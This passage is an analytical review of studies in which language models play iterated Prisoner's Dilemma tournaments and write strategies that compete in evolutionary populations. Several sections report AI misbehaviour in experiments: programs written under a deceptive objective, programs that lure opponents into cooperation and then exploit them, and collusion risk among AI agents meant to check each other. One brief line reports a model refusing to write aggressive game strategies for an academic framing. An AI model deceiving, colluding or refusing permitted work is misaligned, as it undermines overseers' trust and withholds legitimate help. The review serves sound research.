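| Newer | 25% | 77%, 2 copies | 87%, 2 copies | all twelve equal |
| Newer | 75% | 2%, 16 copies | 96%, 0 copies | Gemini (16), Suspicious Tit for Tat (8) |
| Newer, with a random player put back each phase | 10% | 84%, 3 copies | 87%, 2 copies | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |

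In the longer games, the language models survived but did not lead. The Bayesian strategy, which did best against the newer models, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to it.

When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7% and had died out by the third phase. Seven of the ten classic strategies open by cooperating, so an agent that defected on the first move earned 5 points from most opponents, and three matches in four ended before the opponent could retaliate. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent, did well for the same reason.

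When an opponent exploited GPT-4o mini in this tournament and the match continued, the model cooperated again only 16.7% of the time, so Payne and Alloui-Cros are not quite right to describe OpenAI's play as unconditional cooperation. The model's mistake was its opening move, and few matches lasted long enough for its second move to matter.

Gemini's success was also bad for the population. In the last two phases, only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat remained, and they defected against each other and against their own copies. Nearly every player therefore earned about 1 point a move, when each would have earned 3 under universal cooperation.

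Gemini's behaviour falls on the right side of the thresholds in every condition, but this does not show that it worked out when cooperation is worthwhile. The thresholds correspond to termination probabilities of 33% and 50%, and no tournament used a value between 25% and 75%, so a model that simply defects when a match will probably end soon would have produced the same results.

### Strategic fingerprints

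Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated each model's "strategic fingerprint", which is its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. For Tit for Tat, this probability would be 100% if the opponent had cooperated and 0% if it had defected. For Grim Trigger, it would be 100% if both players had cooperated and 0% otherwise.

| Model and tournament | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
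|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% termination | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% termination | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% termination | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% termination | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, three-company tournament | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three-company tournament | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
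| Claude 3 Haiku, three-company tournament | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

After a round of mutual cooperation, all the models nearly always cooperate again, but they differ once either player has defected. Gemini is rarely the first to return to cooperation, and its numbers are close to Grim Trigger's. GPT-4o mini is more forgiving, and in the 25% tournament it was more likely than not to cooperate again after exploiting an opponent.

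The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It began with four copies each of Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the Bayesian strategy and a random player, with a termination probability of 10%. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was by far the most forgiving, cooperating 62.6% of the time immediately after an opponent had exploited it. Gemini and the Bayesian strategy finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, while the random player died out.

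Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute OpenAI's losses to its forgiving play, which more ruthless players exploited. However, Claude was even more forgiving and finished ahead of OpenAI, so forgiveness can't be the whole explanation.

A model's fingerprint can change from one tournament to another. GPT-4o mini forgave exploitation 15.5% of the time in the ordinary 10% tournament and 47.3% of the time in the three-company one, although the payoffs and termination probability were the same and only the opponents differed. Each number is an average over every opponent and every stage of a match, so a first defection by a reliable partner counts the same as a tenth by a random player. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such shifts as a sign that models adapt to their opponents. They may be right, but the shifts also mean that a fingerprint from one tournament isn't a safe basis for predicting play in another.

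### Luck and rounding

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so although their cooperation rates are based on many decisions, they have only one population history per condition. They don't estimate how much a second run would differ. Other researchers have used more repetitions. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, ran each condition of its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma 30 times.

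Rounding is a bigger problem. A strategy with two copies keeps exactly two whenever its relative fitness is between about 0.87 and 1.12. If the average is 2.5, that covers every score from 2.17 to 2.79. In the 25% tournament with newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot". Yet Gemini averaged 2.718 points a move and ranked fourth, while OpenAI averaged 2.657 and ranked eighth. Under the replicator dynamics, small differences like these would shift the shares a little in each phase, and the shifts would add up. Here rounding cancelled those shifts in every phase. Running the same tournament with several hundred agents, or with fractional shares, would show whether the mixture was stable.

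The rule for filling empty places can also exaggerate a lead. In the 10% tournament with newer models, the Bayesian strategy went from two copies to four in a single step. To do that on fitness alone, it would have needed to score 32% above average. If it scored less, it owed at least one of its new copies to the rule that gives spare places to the top scorer. The only change in the 25% tournament with older models may have a similar origin, because Tit for Tat gained a copy in the same phase in which another strategy lost one. (Payne and Alloui-Cros also write that OpenAI's older model declined in that tournament, but their own population table has it at two copies throughout.)

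### Do the written reasons cause the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that language models reason strategically, based mainly on the explanations the models gave for their moves. They had two other language models label a random 10% of these explanations for whether each one mentioned the length of the game and whether it considered the opponent's strategy. Gemini mentioned the game's length about 94% of the time and OpenAI's models 76%. In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves where it mentioned length and in 81.6% of those where it didn't.

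They conclude that a model arrives at its decision by writing the reason, since a justification made up afterwards would not vary so systematically with the moves. But it could, because the prompt contains the termination probability and the opponent's record, and either could affect both the explanation and the move. If an opponent has just defected, a model may write about that opponent and also defect, whether or not the writing contributed to the move. The model writes the reason before the letter, so the reason could influence the choice, but this order doesn't show that it did.

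The mistakes in the models' explanations are better evidence. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini once calculated an average of four, argued that cooperation was worth building over that many rounds, and cooperated. GPT-4o mini once cooperated after writing that both players had cooperated throughout, although its opponent had just defected. Both moves fit the mistaken reasons better than the facts. Still, these are two selected examples, and GPT-4o mini cooperated most of the time anyway.

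An experiment could test whether a model's explanation affects its move by altering the explanation before the model chooses. Without such a test, the explanations are only suggestive. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected similar explanations in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* and warn that these may be rationalisations after the fact. In most of their runs on older models, they did not ask for explanations, because asking a model to explain itself can change what it does.

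Payne and Alloui-Cros's second argument is that models can't have memorised the right moves because the opponents and game lengths were unpredictable. That rules out copying a particular match from the training data, but the models could still have applied familiar advice, such as "defect in a one-shot game", and Gemini's explanations mention Tit for Tat by name.

Another limitation is that the models were relatively small and in some cases already old at the time, as The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* pointed out. All are now several generations behind.

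### Inferring a strategy one decision at a time

A tournament only shows how a model responds to situations that happen to arise. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead presented each possible outcome of the previous round and asked for the model's next move. They asked each question 50 times, including one about the opening move. They called the options L and R, never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked for one letter with no explanation. The answers give a complete strategy with a one-round memory, which they could analyse mathematically.

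In a game of "several rounds" with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, every model cooperated after mutual cooperation. GPT-4o played Grim Trigger, a conditional strategy, without writing out any reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only in the round after an opponent exploits it. Gemini 2.5 Pro played a noisy version of Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and GPT-5's strategy was between that and Forgiver. Only Llama 3.3 sometimes cooperated right after being exploited, 13 times out of 50.

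Pal and colleagues then checked whether each strategy is in equilibrium with itself, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it does. All five strategies pass in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's pass in games that last 100 rounds on average. Forgiver fails because, like Win-Stay Lose-Shift, it cooperates every other round with an opponent that always defects.

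The models were next told that the termination probability was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude played Forgiver at every value, although at 50% a constant defector can exploit it, earning 7.33 points on average where a cooperator earns 6. Llama switched to Grim Trigger and played it regardless of the game's expected length. Grim Trigger is an equilibrium at all four values, though only just at 50%, so it was safe from exploitation. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as games got shorter, as theory would suggest, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of these values, so a clever opponent could exploit them.

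Pal and colleagues also varied the temptation to defect. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10, mutual defection gave each *x*, a lone defector got 10 + *x* and a lone cooperator got 0. A constant defector playing against Forgiver averages 5 + *x*, so Forgiver stops being an equilibrium once *x* exceeds 5, even in an endless game. Claude kept using Forgiver up to *x* = 9. As *x* rose, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection, and GPT-4o moved from Win-Stay Lose-Shift to Grim Trigger. How often Llama cooperated after a defection rose and fell unevenly.

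The clearest failure came when Pal and colleagues had the models play each other for ten rounds and told them the number of rounds. Defecting in the last round gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but only GPT-5 did so, and it did not reason backward to defect in the ninth round too. The other four models cooperated in all ten rounds.

One extra sentence in the prompt often mattered more than the rules of the game. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect always or almost always, while "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, although the basic prompt had already defined the reward as the total number of points. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models a similar goal and saw mostly cooperation, so the exact wording or the choice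 of model must make a large difference. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found that telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. Its results also suggest that a model's behaviour is stable enough to measure, since five to ten test scenarios could be used to predict up to 70% of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

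Pal and colleagues also had the inferred strategies play each other in 15 tournaments, one for each version of the game without a competitive or altruistic instruction. Claude's strategy won 12 of them when each strategy also played a copy of itself, and 11 when it didn't. But the field contained five mostly cooperative strategies, and Forgiver does well against those. It would do worse in a population with many constant defectors.

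### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change a player's choices, because comparisons between payoffs come out the same, as do thresholds such as (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, running 10,000 games on five commercial models with prompts in five languages. In each game, a model played a copy of itself for ten rounds. The original payoffs were penalties in a criminal interrogation, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the other. The study used ten payoff scales, from a hundredth of these values to a thousand times as much.

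| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random and found that chance would very rarely produce ranges this wide. The models also moved in different directions as the penalties grew. Grok went from mostly defecting when the penalties were tiny to mostly cooperating at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. An average over the models would hide most of this. The language of the prompt mattered too, but some of the differences between languages may arise because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties and then told the models to maximise a reward.

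Han and colleagues told each agent that it had either a cooperative or a selfish personality. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Claude and Gemini behaved as instructed at larger scales, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. For Qwen, the gap averaged 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 at the other eight.

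The study doesn't establish why, but the models may sometimes have read the penalties as rewards. The numbers would then still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. The move that Han and colleagues count as cooperation would score 10 or 2, and the other would score 6 or 0. A selfish player would therefore choose the move counted as cooperation and a cooperative player would choose the other, which matches how Qwen and Grok played. Han and colleagues checked that they had recorded and scored the moves correctly, but they note that this doesn't show the models understood the dilemma.

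They also compared the models with a simulated population of 100 players who copy each other by Fermi imitation. The scale of the payoffs does matter in this simulation, because multiplying the payoffs has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength. As payoffs grew, constant defection took over the simulated population, whereas play that resembled it became rarer among the language models as a group. This difference shows that a simulation of imitation can't replace tests of the models themselves, but it reveals little about whether evolutionary models apply to AI, since the language models never copied one another.

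Most of the games did not exactly match any of four standard strategies (Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift). All five models were influenced more by their own previous move than by their partner's, and Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. In the fingerprints from Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament, by contrast, the partner's move had the larger effect on the newer models. A partner's cooperation raised their rate of cooperation by about 54 percentage points on average, and their own previous cooperation raised it by about 37. Reciprocity, which the theory of repeated games relies on, therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

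### Two larger tournaments

*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* extends Payne and Alloui-Cros's design to 28 agents: 12 language models from four companies, 13 classic strategies and 3 learning algorithms. It has five phases with selection by fitness, and varies game length, the randomness of the models' output and what the agents remember about opponents. Most language models kept cooperating at high rates even in short games where theory predicts defection. Only GPT-5 mini adapted its play to game length in a sophisticated way. GPT-4o mini's behaviour at 75% termination was therefore fairly typical, and Gemini's was the exception.

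In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies, with no selection. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or outperformed the best classic strategies, rarely defected first, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

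This is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues don't name the models. They count wins, but Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points even though it can never outscore the opponent it is playing. They also report an average payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperated 81% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4, because a cooperative move never scores more than 3. Unless the two figures cover different rounds, at least one must be wrong.

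### Newer models

Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models trusting and Google's ruthless. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that these differences between companies don't last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

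The same model can behave very differently in two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament but 28.5% of the time in Affonso's tests. Claude was also less forgiving in Affonso's tests than it had been earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of the 25 models, at 71.5%, but it cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected.

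Newer models are also more likely to detect the end of a game, though not all of them defect in response. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. Models also differed when de Melo and colleagues ran 20-round games against scripted opponents. When the opponent had been generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if it had been told that the opponent had a good reputation, so it doesn't defect there under all conditions.

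In other respects the newer models follow incentives more closely. De Melo and colleagues included a game in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other player does. Older models such as GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game, while the newer ones always did. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous opponents and 18% with exploitative ones. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length before answering. GPT-4o mini's generosity in very short games may therefore be a trait of older models.

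There seems to be no evolutionary tournament with models from late 2026. The closest test is *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), which covers GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model chooses between resources for itself and resources for a counterpart, and in some options the model is discontinued and the counterpart gains 10,000 credits. GPT Sol 5.6 became much less willing to make sacrifices of any kind when the evaluation was repeated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition gives players a reason to cooperate more, but the payoffs in this test are different, so the result can't show how GPT Sol 5.6 would play that game.

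## Populations built from strategies that language models write in advance

A language model can also write its whole strategy before play begins, which researchers then turn into a program that plays without the model. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and used a Moran process to see which kinds of strategy take over a small population.

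### From prompt to population

Each model wrote 25 aggressive strategies, 25 cooperative ones and 25 neutral ones in ordinary English, and ChatGPT-4o translated them all into Python. Willis and colleagues call these three instructions attitudes. They repeated the exercise with three prompts. The plain prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. The self-critique prompt also had the model list faults in its strategy and rewrite it. The story prompt described a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and introduced the game only afterwards. (One early story was about academics deciding whether to share their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, but the problem went away when the story was about commercial engineering instead.)

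Each of the 12 agents in the population has an attitude, and for every match it draws one of the 25 programs for that attitude at random. Every agent plays every other for 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The Moran process then uses each agent's total payoff as its fitness and runs until all 12 have the same attitude. Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times in each condition.

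They preferred whole strategies to single moves partly because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their last move. A program can look for patterns, and many of the strategies included code to detect short ones. People can also read and test a program before they deploy it. The model has to be called only once to write a program, however many rounds the program plays, as Willis and colleagues note in their later study of hundreds of agents.

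The population has three attitudes but only about two kinds of behaviour, because the cooperative and neutral programs are almost the same. Both usually open with cooperation and then play something close to Tit for Tat, and those written by ChatGPT-4o cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. The aggressive programs usually open with defection, and those written by ChatGPT-4o cooperated in less than a third of rounds.

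### How many cooperators are enough

With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o's programs earned these average payoffs per round:

| Payoff to | against an aggressive program | against a cooperative program |
|---|---|---|
| an aggressive program | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| a cooperative program | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Aggressive programs do better than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents, and cooperative programs do better against cooperative opponents. Each attitude is therefore evolutionarily stable, and the outcome depends on the starting mix.

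Suppose *c* of the 12 agents are cooperative, counting neutral agents as cooperative. An aggressive agent meets *c* cooperators and 11 − *c* other aggressors, while a cooperator meets *c* − 1 other cooperators and 12 − *c* aggressors. Their total payoffs per round, summed over all 11 matches, are

aggressive: 1.81(11 − *c*) + 2.09*c* = 19.91 + 0.28*c*

cooperative: 1.55(12 − *c*) + 3.00(*c* − 1) = 15.60 + 1.45*c*.

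The two payoffs are equal when *c* is about 3.7. With three cooperators, a cooperator earns 19.95 and an aggressor 20.75. With four, a cooperator earns 21.40 and an aggressor 21.03. Cooperators therefore earn more whenever there are at least four of them.

A population that starts with four agents of each attitude has eight cooperators by this count. Each is 23% more likely to be copied than an aggressor, and only 14% of the runs ended with an all-aggressive population. If attitude made no difference, a third would have. A population that starts with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind is almost exactly at the threshold. Of those runs, 66% ended all aggressive, where the starting share alone would predict 67%. (The published percentages for this case add up to 102, so at least one is slightly wrong.)

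A population can still cross the threshold by chance. The formula for the Moran process, applied to the four payoffs above, predicts that the population will end up aggressive in about 18% of runs from the balanced start and 58% from the mostly aggressive one. With 100 runs, chance could explain the difference between these predictions and the observed figures. The near-perfect match between 66% and 67% is therefore partly a coincidence.

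Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive programs were less effective. With the plain prompt, they earned 1.42 against cooperative programs and 1.56 against each other, so two cooperators in a population of 12 are enough for cooperators to earn more than aggressors. Only 4% of initially balanced populations became entirely aggressive, compared with 36% of those that started mostly aggressive. Willis and colleagues conclude that both models are better at writing cooperative strategies than aggressive ones. They also entered the agents in a tournament against 11 standard strategies written by people. The aggressive agents again did poorly, though Willis and colleagues note that different opponents might have suited aggression better.

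### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, using 500 runs per condition. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that ended with an all-aggressive population for the plain, story and self-critique prompts, in that order. If attitude made no difference, every figure would be about 33 for the balanced start and 67 for the mostly aggressive one. In the noisy conditions, each move has a 10% chance of being flipped.

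| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noisy | Mostly aggressive | Mostly aggressive, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14, 13, 19 | 16, 23, 28 | 66, 35, 49 | 59, 60, 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 14, 16 | 15, 17, 37 | 36, 41, 50 | 41, 61, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
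| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |

Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative endings were the most common kind in ten of the twelve balanced cases without noise, and neutral endings in the other two. This count isn't very informative because cooperative and neutral programs behave similarly. With the plain prompt, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts as an exception because neutral endings outnumbered cooperative ones by 4 runs out of 500. Aggressive endings are better evidence. Without noise, they were less common than expected from the starting share in all twelve balanced cases and all twelve mostly aggressive ones.

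Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the company behind a model is the strongest predictor of the outcome, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros found a similar ranking of the two companies. But the prompt seems to matter at least as much. In mostly aggressive populations without noise, the four new models range from 12% to 36% with the plain prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from 12% to 59% when only the prompt changes. The two Google models also differ from each other. Each company's own model translated its strategies into code, so differences in coding could explain part of any difference between companies.

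The differences between models are also less certain than 500 runs might suggest, because all the runs in a condition draw on the same 75 programs. More runs reduce the effect of luck in the Moran process, but they don't show how much the results would change if the model wrote another 75 programs.

### What self-critique changes

In the original experiment, self-critique made ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies more successful without making the other strategies worse. The newer models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones with the plain prompt and 91% as much after self-critique. The ratio rose for the other three models too. Populations ended up entirely aggressive much more often for Claude and both Gemini models, but only slightly more often for GPT-5.4 Mini.

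Willis and colleagues warn that self-critique could be dangerous because it makes aggression a more viable choice. However, the aggressive programs improved largely by becoming less aggressive. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs earned 1.00 a round against each other, which means they defected almost all the time. After self-critique, they earned 2.43. The gap in cooperation rates between its cooperative and aggressive agents shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

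An "all-aggressive" population of these revised programs therefore gets most of the benefit of cooperation. For Claude, much of the rise in aggressive endings comes from programs labelled "aggressive" that often cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more worrying because its aggressive programs scored only 1.49 against each other after self-critique, about half the payoff from full cooperation, and still took over 56% of mostly aggressive populations.

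### What noise changes

Noise made aggressive endings more common in balanced populations for all four new models under every prompt. In noisy populations that started mostly aggressive, the share of runs that ended all aggressive ranged from 52% to 77%, the highest being for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt. Three of these twelve cases exceeded 67%, although Zúñiga Bolívar counts only two, overlooking the 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

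Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression. With noise, a defection after a run of mutual cooperation could be an accident rather than a deliberate choice, so the other player has less reason to retaliate. The payoffs for the story prompt fit this explanation. Noise raised the payoff of aggressive programs against cooperative ones from 2.29 to 2.53 for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.24 to 2.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

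With the plain prompt, aggressive programs gained very little against cooperative ones. The main change was that cooperative programs did worse against each other. Their average payoff fell from 3.00 to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude. The accidents account for little of this, since two players who always try to cooperate would still average 2.89 with 10% noise. Most of the loss comes from retaliation, which would bring two Tit for Tat players down to an average of 2.25 in a long noisy match, still above the average for Claude's cooperative programs.

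It is unclear whether newer versions of Claude handle noise better. In Zúñiga Bolívar's measurements of balanced populations, noise reduced the share of cooperative endings by an average of 13 percentage points across the three prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older model's figures come from only 100 runs per condition, so the 7-point difference has a standard error of almost 8 points. If noise affected both models equally, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 40% of the time.

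The measure is also questionable because it ignores neutral endings. Noise raised the share of *aggressive* endings by 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By that measure the newer model is more sensitive to noise, though this difference could be chance too. The obvious test is to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the same 500 runs, but Zúñiga Bolívar decided against it, arguing that adding one experiment to settle one result would break with the pre-registered plan. A rerun openly labelled as an addition would still have been more informative than comparing two separate studies.

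### Models from Chinese laboratories

In an August follow-up study, *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four Chinese models write strategies and GPT-5.4 Mini translate them all, which avoided the problem of each company's model translating its own. With the plain prompt and a balanced start, aggressive endings made up 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for GLM-5.1, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 1% for Qwen3-Max. The average is 5%, the same as for the four Western models in the May study. On this measure, the laboratories within each group differ more from one another than the two groups' averages do.

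Cooperative endings were the most common kind in only six of the twelve balanced cases for the Chinese models. Zúñiga Bolívar compares this with nine of twelve for the Western models, but completing some incomplete sets of Gemini strategies from the May study has since raised the Western count to ten. Either way, the comparison is fragile, because several of the Chinese models' cases were close to a tie between cooperative and neutral endings. Their count rose from six to nine when DeepSeek's model instead of GPT-5.4 Mini translated about a tenth of their strategies. The change of translator moved the aggressive shares with the plain prompt by at most 4 points.

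Qwen's figure is low because its aggressive programs did so poorly that they almost never took over. With the plain prompt, they never cooperated, which made them in effect Always Defect, and the cooperative programs stopped cooperating after a single defection. The aggressive programs therefore averaged 1.004 a round against cooperative ones, earning 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the next 999.

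Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to aggressive takeover and GLM with DeepSeek as prone to it. Qwen was resistant only without noise. With noise and the plain prompt, the share of Qwen runs ending in aggressive takeover rose from 1% to 44% when populations started balanced and from 19% to 77% when they started mostly aggressive. Kimi's shares rose to 28% and 59%.

All the prompts were in English. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the language of the prompt affected models' strategies more than the choice of model did, with constant defection most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. Chinese prompts might therefore have given different results.

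### Programs that read each other's code

The programs described so far can react only to an opponent's moves. In an open-source game, each program can also read the opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) traces the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that reading code can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

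The weakness of this solution is that changing a single variable name stops two otherwise identical programs from matching. Working out what unfamiliar code will do is much harder than checking for an exact match. Glass recounts that in an open tournament in 2013, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models may be able to do this analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the original code and 84% on versions with all names replaced by meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that involve randomness.

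They then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, with one of three objectives. The payoff-maximising objective was to get the highest score. The cooperative objective was to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and the deceptive one allowed misleading the opponent wherever that helped. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own. During a match, each program could also read the opponent's current code.

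The programs relied on reading their opponents' code mainly in the first match. Later programs responded more to the history of moves, while the model adapted between matches. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up close to Tit for Tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs between the three kinds of agent into the replicator equation to find out which objective would survive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix determined which kind took over.

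Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. If both players take every coin they can, their gains and losses cancel out on average, while both do well if each takes only its own colour. The payoff-maximising agents took over from any mixed starting population. They suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because reciprocity is easy to program there, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space and movement.

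The stability of deception is less alarming than it sounds, because agents with the deceptive objective didn't earn much more than their opponents. "Deceptive" describes the instruction, and a program written under it may succeed for reasons unrelated to deception. The payoffs come from one model and ten repetitions per pairing, and small errors in them could change which populations are stable.

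Other researchers have changed what players can see or how they interpret it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that replicator dynamics selected more cooperation when formal programs had more information about each other. They regard this as a risk where AI agents are supposed to check one another's work. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models infer what an opponent's code means, so they don't need a formal proof of what it will do.

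Glass uses nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. The players take turns either splitting 60 units equally with another player or keeping them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and decides what the player whose turn it is would do. The strategy that shares only with those who would share with it came first, always sharing came second to last, and always keeping everything came last.

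However, sharing lowers a player's score only slightly in this setup. Glass scores an amount *v* as ln(1 + *v*), so keeping 60 instead of 30 adds only 0.68 to a player's score, while receiving 30 instead of nothing adds 3.43. One extra share received therefore makes up for sharing five times. Conditional sharing would be less attractive if each additional unit were worth the same.

### Fixed strategies, prompted attitudes and no mutation

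In the Moran simulations, a program can react to its opponent within a match, but nobody rewrites it when it loses, as real users and developers would. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, five models repeatedly revised their programs against a collection of the best earlier ones. Some of the resulting programs cooperated and outperformed standard reciprocal strategies. Others behaved well at first, drew the opponent into cooperating and then exploited it. A cooperative population that resists 25 fixed aggressive programs might not resist programs that a model wrote to exploit it.

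In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model also improves its program over several rounds of feedback. But every player in the group runs the same program, so this revision does not test whether a less cooperative variant could exploit the others and spread.

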